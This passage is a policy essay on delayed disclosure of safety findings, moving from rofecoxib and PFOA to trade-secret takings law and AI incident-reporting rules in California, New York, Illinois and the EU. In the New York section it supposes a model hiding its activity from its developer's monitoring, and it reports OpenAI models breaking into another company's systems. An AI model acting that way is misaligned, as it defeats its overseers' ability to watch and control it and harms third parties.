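The history of rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx from 1999, gives a rough measure of the harm caused by delay. Merck withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004, after the APPROVe trial showed that it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes. In 2009, Joseph Ross of Mount Sinai School of Medicine and colleagues asked how much earlier Merck's own data could have revealed the danger. They pooled 30 trials that had compared rofecoxib with a placebo and recalculated the risk using only the data available at each date. They counted deaths and events caused by blood clots, such as heart attacks.

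| Data available by | Risk on rofecoxib relative to placebo | 95% confidence interval | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2000 | 2.18 | 0.93 to 5.81 | 0.07 |
| June 2001 | 1.35 | 1.00 to 1.96 | 0.05 |
| April 2002 | 1.39 | 1.07 to 1.80 | 0.02 |
| September 2004 | 1.43 | 1.16 to 1.76 | below 0.001 |

A ratio of 1.35 means the risk was 35 per cent higher. The P value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the drug had no effect, and researchers conventionally treat about 0.05 as the threshold for a real signal. The P value for the heart risk reached that threshold in June 2001, three years and three months before Merck withdrew the drug.

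The June 2001 date is open to challenge, because repeatedly testing a growing set of data makes a false alarm more likely and that result only just reached the threshold. April 2002 is a safer choice, and still almost two and a half years before the withdrawal. MDedge's *Was Rofecoxib CV Risk Evident in 2001?* reports that Merck called the methods flawed and the conclusions wrong, and said that all the researchers were or had been consultants for people suing the company. But the estimated extra risk stayed between 35 and 43 per cent after June 2001, and a chance result would probably have faded as data accumulated.

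Outsiders could not have done this calculation at the time. Six of the trials became public only through litigation, and according to MDedge they and other undisclosed data covered 36 per cent of the patients in placebo-controlled trials before APPROVe. A researcher at the FDA's Office of Drug Safety estimated in 2005 that rofecoxib had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious coronary heart disease in the United States. The estimate covers all the years the drug was on the market, so it doesn't show how many of those cases a warning in 2001 or 2002 would have prevented.

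*Reporting Mortality Findings in Trials of Rofecoxib for Alzheimer Disease* (Psaty and Kronmal, 2008) gives a smaller count, based on internal documents from the litigation, in which Kronmal had worked for a plaintiff's lawyer. Merck was testing whether rofecoxib could prevent or slow Alzheimer's disease. In April 2001, its own statistician counted deaths among everyone who had entered two of the trials, including people who had stopped taking the drug. There were 34 deaths among 1,069 patients assigned to rofecoxib and 12 among 1,078 assigned to placebo, so the risk of death was about three times as high with rofecoxib.

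Merck did not send the FDA that combined analysis until 2003. Its safety report of July 2001 apparently left out deaths more than 14 days after a patient stopped the drug, and listed 29 deaths on the drug and 17 on placebo. The FDA still noticed the excess and asked in December whether the people overseeing the trials knew about it. Merck replied that the differences were "most consistent with chance fluctuations". It had told none of the ethics boards, and the larger trial had no independent safety board.

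That trial continued for about two more years, and in 2002 its participants gave fresh consent to an extension. In the extra time, 20 people on rofecoxib and 12 on placebo died, about eight excess deaths. The number is small and chance could account for some of it, but Merck could have told these people what it had found.

Merck gave a reason for its silence other than commercial secrecy. Neither the trial's staff nor the Merck employees monitoring it knew which patients were taking the drug, and the company said it would not reveal this without a clear safety problem. Revealing it can ruin a trial, but an independent safety board avoids this because its members can see each group's results, and stop the trial if necessary, while everyone else remains uninformed. Psaty and Kronmal believe such a board would have stopped this trial early.

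### PFOA: the company that did not report

DuPont used perfluorooctanoic acid (PFOA) to make Teflon at a plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia. In 1981 its supplier, 3M, told DuPont that PFOA had caused eye defects in the young of exposed rats. DuPont tested pregnant workers and found that PFOA had passed from a mother to her baby. Two of seven babies born to exposed workers had eye or facial defects, which was alarming, though seven births were too few to establish a cause. In 1984 the company detected PFOA in local drinking water, and in 1991 it found a level in one district's supply that exceeded its own safety guideline. Customers of a nearby water district first received a notice about the chemical in 2000, about sixteen years after DuPont detected it in local water.

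In 2004 EPA brought a case against DuPont, alleging that the company had withheld its findings about mothers and babies and about the water. TSCA requires companies to tell EPA immediately about information suggesting that a chemical poses a substantial risk. DuPont settled in December 2005 for $16.5 million, without admitting liability. A panel of epidemiologists appointed by the parties to a residents' lawsuit later studied the local population, and by 2012 it had found probable links between PFOA and six diseases, including kidney and testicular cancer.

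The harm from this delay is harder to calculate than for rofecoxib, because the panel's findings rested on evidence that nobody had in 1984 and DuPont's early results concerned different harms. But for sixteen years, residents lost the chance to switch to bottled water or ask for filters. The body takes roughly two to four years to remove half the PFOA in the blood, so exposure continues for years after somebody stops drinking the water.

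Section 14(b) couldn't have helped them, because it applies only to studies that EPA already has. A duty to publish immediately therefore works only if someone also enforces a duty to report. In December 2024, EPA wrote a rule requiring the makers of 16 chemicals to hand over unpublished health and safety studies, but it announced in *Update on the Status of TSCA Health and Safety Reporting Rule* (2025) that it would reconsider the rule. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond reports in its mid-year TSCA update that EPA has postponed the deadline for those studies to May 2027.

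### The FDA's rejection letters

The Food and Drug Administration has recently moved towards immediate publication. When it declines to approve a drug, it sends the company a complete response letter listing the drug's deficiencies. The public used to depend mainly on the company's account of it. In July 2025, the FDA published more than 200 of these letters, and it later began releasing letters for unapproved drugs soon after sending them.

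BioSpace's *FDA asks 2,200 drug developers to make trial results public* reports that the letters often contain redactions to protect intellectual property. Ritu Baral, an analyst at the investment bank TD Cowen, told the publication that investors had unanimously welcomed the letters and that companies could no longer easily misrepresent the FDA's reasons. This is one analyst's opinion, and it concerns investors rather than patients. Speaking about trial results in general, FDA commissioner Marty Makary said companies have an ethical obligation to publish them "regardless of the data's influence on the company's share price".

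The legal challenge concerns letters about drugs that are not yet approved. FDA regulations generally keep the contents of an application private until approval. In RAPS's *Expert*, a 2026 report from a professional society for regulatory staff, the attorney Eva Temkin claims that releasing these letters violates those regulations and the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make and change rules. If she is right, the agency could try to change its regulations after public consultation, so her objection is more about how the FDA acted than about whether the public should see the letters.

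The article also reports a concern that prompt release may hinder discussion between the FDA and companies. An applicant might write more guardedly if a rival could soon read the reply. The argument from risk is weaker here than it was for rofecoxib, because patients outside trials usually cannot take a drug that the FDA has rejected. It would be stronger if the drug were already on sale for another illness or in another country.

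### What could go wrong

Critics of immediate publication warn that raw results mislead people, as happened with rofecoxib, but the remedy in that case was more publication. *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* (2004), a review of the drug's trials in *The Lancet*, recounts how a trial in 2000 found more heart attacks among patients on rofecoxib than among those on naproxen, an older painkiller. Researchers attributed the difference to naproxen, which they thought protected the heart, and many readers of the published result were reassured. Trials against a placebo could show whether rofecoxib itself was harmful, but Merck had not published some of them.

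Early warnings can also cause harm. In October 1995, British drug regulators warned doctors, before the underlying studies had appeared, that newer contraceptive pills doubled the risk of blood clots. The risk had risen from about one in 7,000 women to two in 7,000. Many women stopped taking the pill, and an estimated 13,000 additional abortions followed in England and Wales the next year. A warning that included these figures might have prevented much of the panic. This is a good reason to publish a finding with its size and uncertainty, and perhaps to spend a few weeks checking it, but it doesn't justify waiting until the product has earned back its costs.

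The objection that early publication discourages testing is harder to answer. Merck ran APPROVe to test whether rofecoxib could prevent bowel growths, a new use it could sell, and the trial exposed the heart risk instead. A company that expected to publish any sign of danger immediately might run fewer such trials. Supporters can reply that regulators should require the important tests, as the FDA does before it approves a drug. This reply is weaker for chemicals, because TSCA requires a company to submit the data it has on a new chemical but does not automatically require it to produce more. Without a testing requirement, a strict publication rule could leave the public knowing less.

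Critics also point out that some details are dangerous to publish, such as the charger command in the battery report. A reader who replied to the Transformer article similarly asked how AI developers could be open without leaking sensitive information to other laboratories or hostile states. Withholding the command to protect customers is compatible with the moral case against commercial delay. The company could still announce on the first day that overcharging makes the battery burn, and tell people to unplug it.

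## Protect secrets for as long as they have value

Customers don't need the battery company's electrolyte recipe to protect themselves from a fire. Opponents of fixed expiry dates see no reason to make the company publish it after ten years, or thirty, if a rival could still profit from it. They would let protection last until the secret leaks or loses its value, as ordinary trade secret law already does.

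Their main worry is that nobody can undo a mistaken publication. An official who keeps a worthless secret too long can still release it later, but if a valuable one is released too early, rivals will know it, and its owner cannot stop them, the way a patent holder could, from using it.

A date chosen in advance also doesn't reflect how long a particular secret will stay valuable. Suppose the battery company files its recipe and its price list for the coming season on 1 March 2027, under a flat ten-year limit. The price list is worthless by 2028, but the recipe may still be the reason customers choose the battery in 2045. The limit protects the price list for about nine years too long and exposes the recipe at least eight years too early. Changing the length of the limit would reduce one of these errors but increase the other.

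Supporters of a limit can answer that TSCA allows unlimited renewals. This meets much of the objection, but in making this argument they also accept that a secret's value should decide how long protection lasts. Congress went further for recipes and exempted them from the ten-year limit.

### Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto

Opponents of expiry dates in the United States also have a constitutional argument. The Fifth Amendment prohibits the government from taking private property for public use without fair payment. If a trade secret is property, a law that makes it public may be a taking.

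According to the Supreme Court's opinion in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on the health, safety and environmental data it gave the government to register its pesticides. Developing a pesticide could take 14 to 22 years, and companies usually could not expect a return until then. If protection for a research secret had a time limit that began when the company first recorded it, the protection could run out before the company had sold anything.

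Rivals wanted the data because they could use them to register similar products without repeating the tests. In 1978, Congress let EPA use one company's data to assess another's application, subject to periods of exclusive use and compensation. It also let EPA disclose most health and safety data to the public. Monsanto sued over both changes.

The Court held that the data were property to the extent that Missouri law treated them as trade secrets. It noted that a company can sell a trade secret or place it in a trust. It also held that disclosure destroys the property, even if Monsanto could still use the data, because the value lies in keeping competitors out.

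Whether disclosure would be a taking depended mainly on what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it submitted the data, which lawyers call a "reasonable investment-backed expectation". Congress had changed the disclosure rules twice, so the Court's answer varied with the submission date.

| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the pesticide law provided | Would disclosure be a taking? |
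|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | It barred disclosure of formulas but did not mention health and safety data | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | Companies could mark data as trade secrets, and EPA could not disclose data that qualified | Yes, for data that Monsanto had marked and that were trade secrets under state law |
| From 1 October 1978 | EPA could disclose most health and safety data at any time | No |

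Monsanto had submitted the data of 1972 to 1978 under an explicit guarantee of confidentiality, which the government could not break without paying. Monsanto had no such promise for the earlier data. The Trade Secrets Act already made it a crime for federal employees to disclose secrets without authority, but the Court did not read it as a guarantee of confidentiality. It reasoned that a company in such a closely regulated industry should have foreseen that Congress might authorise disclosure. Justice O'Connor disagreed and would have treated public disclosure of the pre-1972 data as a taking too. From October 1978, Monsanto knew the terms under which its data could be disclosed. The Court observed that if Monsanto valued the data more than its American sales, it could choose to sell the pesticide only abroad.

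The decision only partly supports opponents of expiry dates. It establishes that publication can be a taking, but the Court protected Monsanto's reliance on a promise and did not hold that secrecy must last as long as the secret has value. The Court found no constitutional defect in the provisions, lifted the lower court's ban on using them, and left Monsanto to claim compensation afterwards, so Hattingh is wrong to describe it as having struck down part of the law. A government that is willing to pay compensation can therefore publish even a secret it promised to keep.

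### Philip Morris v. Reilly

A later case protected secrets that the government had never promised to keep. Massachusetts required tobacco companies to give the state a list of every ingredient except tobacco in each brand, by relative amount. The state could publish the lists if doing so might reduce risks to public health. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), the First Circuit, the federal appeals court for most of New England, ruled that the law took the companies' property without payment.

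In Hattingh's reading, the companies could reasonably expect secrecy because American law had traditionally let them keep their ingredients secret. That goes beyond *Monsanto*, in which the government's habit of not publishing the early data gave the company no protection. Part of the difference may come from the kind of information involved. Monsanto's data described its pesticides' effects on people and the environment, while the tobacco lists were close to recipes, and even the 1947 pesticide law had forbidden officials to reveal formulas.

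According to the summary in Tobacco Control Laws' *Philip Morris, Inc. v. Reilly c/w United States Tobacco Co. v. Reilly* (2002), the First Circuit also considered the health benefits to Massachusetts speculative and the harm to the companies from losing their secrets enormous. The court said the state had offered the companies no substantial benefit in return and could not make them surrender their secrets as a condition of selling a legal product.

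The ruling is a weak precedent, though, because the two judges in the majority gave different reasons. Musser (2026) explains in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* that one judge thought publication destroys a trade secret's whole value and is therefore automatically a taking. The other would have kept that automatic rule for land, but thought the law still failed the usual test, which weighs the economic loss, the owner's expectations and the character of the government's action. Musser knows of no other case in which a court has invalidated an entire statute for taking trade secrets. The Massachusetts law also gave the companies no way to claim compensation, whereas the pesticide law in *Monsanto* sent disputes about payment for reused data to arbitration.

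### Could today's redactions block tomorrow's rules?

Hattingh thinks AI legislation could create the kind of expectation that protected Philip Morris. In 2025 he examined bills in New York, California, Michigan and Illinois that would require developers to publish their safety protocols. Each bill let a developer redact its trade secrets, with no exception for information the public needs to understand a catastrophic risk.

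He fears that when a legislature later wants some of that information published, developers could argue that they invested in their secrets under a law that always allowed them to redact, and that the new rule is a taking. *Philip Morris* strengthens this argument because developers might not need an explicit promise. The tobacco companies could point to a long legal tradition, but AI law has hardly any history, so the first statutes will do much to settle what developers can reasonably expect.

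Hattingh would limit the right from the start. Developers could not redact a trade secret if the public needed it to be reasonably informed about a model's catastrophic risks or the developer's measures against them. They could still redact for other reasons, such as public safety. He would also let the state contest redactions, but he considers the limit more important because it would shape expectations even if officials never contested one.

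The danger is real but probably smaller than he suggests. A redaction clause lets a developer leave certain information out of a document now, but it doesn't guarantee that the rule will never change. The 1972 pesticide law went further by forbidding EPA to disclose data that companies had already submitted, and *Monsanto* protected only data submitted while that guarantee was in force. If a court treated AI redactions the same way, a stricter law passed in 2029 might require payment for secrets redacted from older documents but not for those redacted from new ones. A court that followed *Philip Morris* might protect the new ones as well.

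### Does an announced date answer the objection?

Supporters of time limits reply that a company that submits information under a ten-year limit has no reason to expect secrecy for longer. *Monsanto* closely supports this argument. The Court held Monsanto to the pesticide law's time limits on exclusive use and compensation because the company knew them when it submitted the data.

The Ninth Circuit tested this reply in *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025). A 2018 Oregon law makes drug manufacturers report information about their prices, and the state must publish any trade secrets they report if the public interest requires it. PhRMA, the manufacturers' trade association, argued that every such publication would be a taking. The court disagreed. It found the law essentially the same as the 1978 pesticide rules, because manufacturers knew when they reported that the state might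 publish the information. It also doubted that the automatic rule for a total loss of value applies to trade secrets at all.

The court decided only that some disclosures would be lawful. Oregon had received thousands of claimed trade secrets but had never published one, so the court had no particular disclosure to judge. A manufacturer could still sue over the disclosure of a specific secret.

The reply also assumes that the company had a real choice. Monsanto could have refused to register its pesticides, but the First Circuit did not accept that permission to sell a legal product was a fair exchange for a secret. The Supreme Court took a similar view in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), when the government demanded 47 per cent of a raisin grower's crop and let him sell the rest. But the Court distinguished this from laws that make companies disclose the hazards of dangerous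 substances before selling them. An announced date is therefore easier to defend for information about a hazard than for a recipe. Musser reports that legal scholars disagree about the general question. Some think that a company without a promise of secrecy has no claim, while others think the government cannot make a company give up property in exchange for a licence.

Secrets older than the law raise another problem. Suppose the battery company perfected its recipe in 2020, a legislature imposed a ten-year limit in 2026, and the company submitted the recipe in 2027. Under *Monsanto*, the relevant law is the law at the time of submission, when the company knew about the limit. But the Ninth Circuit also considered the law in force when an owner acquires its property, and in 2020 there was no limit. Oregon avoided this problem because its trade secret law had allowed disclosure in the public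 interest since 1987.

Even when advance notice defeats a company's legal claim, the company still loses its secret, and it may invest less or avoid the market. *Monsanto* contains a little evidence against this concern, since the company expanded its research and kept submitting data after 1978. But this was one company, and the law also gave it a period of exclusive use.

The AI company xAI has sided with PhRMA. Its *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026) warns the Supreme Court that the Ninth Circuit's reasoning would let states force any company in a highly regulated industry to reveal its secrets, including xAI's training data. The brief overstates the ruling, which left claims about particular secrets open. But the underlying worry is reasonable, because if notice were always enough, a legislature could abolish any trade secret by announcing its plans early.

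On 22 June 2026, the Supreme Court asked the federal government for its views on whether to hear the case. Morgan (2026), a lawyer at the pro-business Washington Legal Foundation, cites an estimate that the Court eventually takes 70 to 75 per cent of such cases. A ruling for PhRMA could make an announced expiry date a much weaker defence.

### Model weights, training methods and test results

Among AI developers' secrets, model weights suit this position best. Weights are the numbers a developer gets by training a model, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Musser explains that copyright requires a human author, while weights come from a mathematical process, and that patents don't cover abstract ideas such as a description of a new algorithm. Trade secret law is often a developer's only legal protection, and publication would end it. Ordinary readers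 also can't learn about a model's dangers from its weights. Hattingh notes that researchers may sometimes need weights to study a risk, but a developer can give researchers access without publishing them.

Protecting secrets for as long as they have value makes sense for training methods because nobody can say in advance how long a method will stay useful. A way of selecting data might help a developer build several generations of models, or a rival might discover it next month. But the case for protection depends on how much detail the law requires developers to disclose. California's AB 2013 requires them to publish "high-level" information about their training data. The research group LawAI points out that the law has no exception for trade secrets. xAI sued in December 2025, arguing that the law takes its property.

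In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend AB 2013. According to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), the judge accepted that dataset details could hypothetically be trade secrets but found that xAI had described its own too abstractly. xAI has appealed. The ruling suggests that a developer must identify a particular secret and show that the required summary would reveal it.

This position fits safety test results poorly. The company's secrets in *Monsanto* were safety data, but much of their value to rivals came from the registration system, in which one company's tests could help another get a product approved. An AI developer in California needs no approval, so a rival that learns someone else's model failed a test gains no such shortcut and still has to test its own model.

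A result could have commercial value if it revealed an ability that rivals didn't know a model could have. That value shrinks once customers can use the model and find the ability, so the argument for secrecy is strongest for models that a developer uses only in-house. The legal claim is also weaker for safety information. The Ninth Circuit said that expectations of secrecy may be especially low for health and safety information about drugs, given the long history of disclosure rules. Musser adds that states have traditionally had more freedom to regulate property when protecting public health, and that courts might extend this to rules on frontier developers' safety testing.

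The case for long-term secrecy is stronger for a test's procedure than for its result, because a rival could reuse the procedure on its own models. A legislature could protect an unusual procedure for as long as it stayed valuable and still require the developer to publish the result immediately. Readers would then have to take the result on trust, unless a regulator or an outside reviewer had examined the procedure.

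## Tell regulators now and the public later: AI laws and proposals

An official can read a secret test procedure without publishing it, so some people want regulators or vetted reviewers to get safety findings immediately and in full, while the public waits or gets a summary. Under Rule B in the battery example, the regulator gets the whole report within ten days and can order a recall, while the public waits another year.

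The battery's owners also have to wait, although a warning would let them unplug the charger. The case for delay is stronger for AI, because much of the danger that frontier developers test for falls on people who could do little with a warning. If a model can help somebody make a biological weapon, a customer who stops using the model is no safer. The public could still check the developer's work or press a legislature to act, so this argument supports telling officials first but gives little support for never telling anyone else.

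Sixteen companies accepted a version of this position at the AI summit in Seoul in 2024. They promised to be open about how they manage risk, unless publication would increase the risk or reveal commercial information out of proportion to the benefit, and to share more detailed information with "trusted actors", including their home governments. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) describes what this could mean before training starts. A company might tell the public only that its security is good enough to meet its commitments, and tell its government which of five security levels it has reached and how it protects the model. Officials could also compare the computing power the company plans to use with the abilities it expects the model to have, and ask questions if the two don't match.

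Belfield would weigh the public benefit of disclosing commercial information against the help it gives competitors. Announcing training dates, for instance, would help schools and job centres prepare. The Seoul commitments set no date for publishing details that a company has shared only with officials.

American aviation has an older system of this kind. In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain, and United had warned its own pilots but not TWA's. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and NASA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. NASA runs it because pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics send confidential reports. NASA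 removes the identifying details, alerts the FAA and others to urgent hazards, and puts many of the reports in a public database. The FAA normally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reported it within ten days, but the system does not protect people who report accidents or crimes.

### California

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. A frontier developer that discovers a critical safety incident must report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The 15-day report needs only a few facts and a short description, and the developer may amend it after learning more but doesn't have to, so officials may never get a full explanation of what went wrong.

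The office also receives information about models that outsiders cannot use. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must send the office a summary every three months of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own use of its models. The developer can choose another "reasonable" schedule by telling the office in writing.

The public gets much less information. According to the text in AGORA, the state's public records law does not apply to incident reports, reports on the risks of internal use, or reports from employees who raise concerns. This exemption has no end date.

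Instead, the office must send the Legislature and the Governor a yearly report of anonymised, aggregated information about incidents. The first is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the official list of agency reports. The list has a column for a link to each report, so the public will probably be able to read them. But the office must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The report covers only incidents that the office has reviewed, and the law sets no deadline for a review, so an incident not reviewed by the end of December will not be reported for another year.

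Aggregation may not hide developers' identities well with so few companies. Only developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations have to report, and there may be few incidents in most years. If the office reviews just one incident, it has no others to combine it with, and a description detailed enough to be useful might identify the developer. NASA, by contrast, receives so many reports that it can publish individual ones without exposing the pilot.

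SB 53 requires developers to explain redactions in the documents they publish, which are their safety frameworks and their reports on new models. When a developer releases a model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The office receives no fuller version of this report, so for released models the law gives officials no more information than the public.

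### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It copies much of SB 53, including the definition of a critical safety incident, but gives developers only 72 hours to report. The time limit starts when the developer determines that an incident has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe so. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), Governor Kathy Hochul had proposed California's 15-day limit and a duty to report only definite incidents, but legislative leaders negotiated the stricter rule.

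Suppose an engineer finds logs on Friday 5 March 2027 strongly suggesting that a model has been hiding its activity from the developer's monitoring software, and an investigation confirms this on 19 March. If the logs were enough to support a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred, the developer would have to report it to New York by Monday 8 March. In California, the developer could argue that it discovered the incident only on 19 March and so had until 3 April to report it. Neither state would mention the incident in a yearly report before 1 January 2028, 302 days after the engineer found the logs.

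New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which rewrote the act in 2026, sends the reports to an office in the Department of Financial Services. Large developers pay the office's running costs, which should make it less dependent on the state budget than EPA is on Congress. They must also get the office's agreement before changing the quarterly schedule for their summaries of internal risk, whereas a developer in California only has to give notice. New York's first yearly report is due on 1 January 2028 and will contain information about incidents and recommendations for changing the law.

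The bill may contain a drafting mistake. New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), the reporting rule as it now stands in the state's code, exempts reports on internal use from public records requests if the developer made them under section 1421. But the duty to send the quarterly summaries is in section 1422, so someone could argue that the exemption doesn't cover them. However, section 1422 also requires the office to limit access to authorised staff, and a court would probably keep the summaries confidential.

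Illinois passed SB 315 by large majorities in May 2026, and the governor later signed it. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, or 24 if it poses an imminent danger, according to Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. They must report to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General, who can sue them. LegiScan's bill summary, *IL SB0315* (2026), lists periodic summaries of internal risk and an exemption from the state's freedom of information law. The agency will publish a yearly aggregate report on incidents. This report must omit trade secrets, as in the other two states, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Hoodline's *Illinois Puts Big AI on the Hot Seat* (2026), a local news report written before the governor signed, gives the law's start date as 1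 January 2028.

Illinois also requires an independent audit every year. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that the audits start in 2028, a year after most of the law takes effect, which gives auditors time to learn the work. According to the law firm McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving the audit. It must also send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the emergency agency, so officials will normally read the same version as the public. The developer must keep the full report for as long as it offers the model and for five years afterward.

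### The European code of practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closer to full disclosure to regulators. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Act requires developers of the riskiest models to report serious incidents without undue delay, whether or not they have signed the code.

The code's deadline for the first report runs from the day the developer learns that its model was involved. The developer has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. It must then update the report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and file a final report within 60 days after that. These later reports are a large advantage over the American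 state laws, which allow a developer to add to its first report but don't require it.

Developers must also give the European Commission's AI Office a full report on each model's risks and safeguards, normally by the model's release date. They may redact it only where national security law requires. Charnock, Williams and colleagues add that the code generally requires independent external evaluators to test the models. The public gets a summary of the report only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks. The summary leaves out sensitive commercial information. The code doesn't require developers to publish anything about incidents.

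| Rule | When officials learn of an incident | What officials learn about models used in-house | What the public learns about incidents | What the public learns about evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | Summaries every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses | Anonymised yearly report from 1 January 2027 | Summary when the developer releases the model |
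| New York RAISE Act | Within 72 hours, or 24 if there is imminent danger | Summaries every three months, or on a schedule the office accepts | Anonymised yearly report from 1 January 2028 | Summary when the developer releases the model |
| Illinois SB 315 | Within 72 hours, or 24 if there is imminent danger | Periodic summaries | Anonymised yearly report from 1 January 2028 | Summary when the developer releases the model, and a redacted audit report each year from 2028 |
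| EU code of practice | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | No regular summary | Nothing required | Summary, if necessary to assess or reduce serious risks |

From January 2027, a developer that operates in all three states will have to meet the 72-hour deadline, so California's 15 days will matter less. A more important difference will be that the state laws and the European code cover different events. When OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems in July 2026, nobody was hurt. Under California's definition, OpenAI would have to report such a break-in only if it caused catastrophic harm, such as more than a billion dollars of damage, or met the law's narrow test for models that deceive their developer. The European code explicitly lists serious cybersecurity breaches.

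None of the four rules sets a date when the public can read individual AI incident reports. The public sees these reports only as part of yearly totals. By contrast, chemical secrets under TSCA come up for review after ten years.

### Who can challenge a redaction?

The documents that developers publish may contain redactions, and Hattingh argues that nobody has a proper way to challenge them. None of the four draft bills he examined set a standard for what justifies a redaction or gave the government a procedure for disputing a company's justification. Almost any valuable secret can qualify as a trade secret, so a company can often make an arguable case for hiding a passage that it wants to hide for other reasons, and the redaction stands unless a court hears the question.

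The draft bills outside California let the attorney general ask for the unredacted text. Hattingh thought this might discourage exaggerated claims, but he noted that no official had to ask, and that the bills did not explain what an official could do after reading it. The enacted laws do little to address his criticism. SB 53 gives officials no express right to see the unredacted version, and the New York bill of 2026 dropped the right in the earlier draft. Both laws require the developer to keep the full text for five years but do not name anyone who may read it.

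His criticism needs qualifying, because the laws permit only redactions that are "necessary" to protect a secret or another listed interest. If a large developer fails to publish a compliant document, New York's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The Attorney General could therefore sue over an unjustified redaction, and might use ordinary investigative powers to demand the full text. But the office would first have to suspect that the redaction was unjustified, based on the developer's own description of a passage the office couldn't read.

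Hattingh instead proposes that the developer send its redactions and reasons to the attorney general, who would check them against the legal standard. If the attorney general disagreed, the developer would get a hearing and could suggest another way to tell the public what it needs to know. It would then publish the corrected version. Hattingh notes that federal law on hazardous chemicals already works somewhat like this and lets members of the public petition for a challenge. The cost would depend on whether the attorney general had to review every redaction or could pick a few. EPA's backlog suggests that picking a few would be wiser, provided that companies could not predict which.

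Illinois's auditors could fill part of the gap, since they will check compliance with the whole law. Hattingh doubted this when he read the draft. An auditor that the developer chooses and that has a much broader job to do may lack the interest and expertise to decide whether a testing method is a trade secret.

### Reports every quarter

The state laws tie public reports on evaluations to the release of a model. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, thinks this is the wrong time and that developers should publish every quarter, or perhaps within a month of a release.

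One of his reasons is that companies already rush when they release a model. A report that could hold up the release would put its writers under great pressure to finish on time, whatever the quality. It would also waste the time of safety researchers, who would have to drop other work. Outside evaluators get little time before a release, which supports his point. A quarterly deadline would also cause some rushing, but a report that took a few days longer would not delay a product.

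Greenblatt also believes that most of the risk comes from what companies do with their models internally, before or instead of releasing them. A thief could steal the weights of an unreleased model, and the company's staff may give it more freedom than any customer would. A rule tied to release may lead companies and officials to think a model is safe until then. It also gives a developer worried about its report a reason to keep the model in-house.

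Greenblatt would therefore require some public reporting on unreleased models if they are clearly more capable than the ones customers can use and the company has used them for longer than a set period. To reduce the burden, the rule might apply only to models above a certain level of ability. The company could delay publication, and he thinks a few months would probably be acceptable. The delay would give the company time to decide what to disclose and make it less likely to reveal a coming product.

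He leaves the exact periods open. Suppose the rule covers models in use for more than three months and allows a further three-month delay. If a developer starts using a powerful new model on 1 February 2027, the rule covers it from 1 May. The next quarterly report is due on 30 June, and the delay moves publication to 30 September. If the developer releases the model on 1 September, SB 53 requires it to publish a report by then, so the quarterly rule adds little. If the developer never releases the model, only the quarterly rule requires a public report about it.

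In this example the company uses the model for eight months before the public reads about its risks. Greenblatt accepts that quarterly reports may come after the danger has begun. He considered requiring a report before a company starts using a model internally, but thinks this rule would increase the haste, become hard to define as training methods grow more complex, and meet more resistance from companies. Officials and the public would instead use the last model's results as evidence about the next one. This works only if progress is gradual and each model's safeguards are strong enough for the models the company might build over the next several months, ideally six.

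That is a demanding condition. Greenblatt himself would want more frequent reports if AI systems began to speed up AI research a great deal. Charnock, Williams and colleagues argue that outside scrutiny should be continuous because progress is rapid. A delay of a few months seems defensible for the public version, but that doesn't justify making officials wait too. Under a combined rule, the quarterly summaries that California and New York already require could go to officials on time, and a public version could follow three months later.

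Officials would also need to know what belongs in those summaries. SB 53 asks for a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk, but the summary need not say how widely staff use the model or what it is allowed to do. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose a fuller list in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML. The list has four categories: the model's capabilities, how the company uses it, its safety measures, and how the company governs its use. For each category, they weigh the benefits of disclosure against the risks and look for ways to reduce those risks. They intend the list for public documents as well as for the private reports that the state laws and the European code require. A common list would also help when publication is delayed, because an official could compare the private report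 with the public version and see what the company had left out.

### Reviewers inside the company

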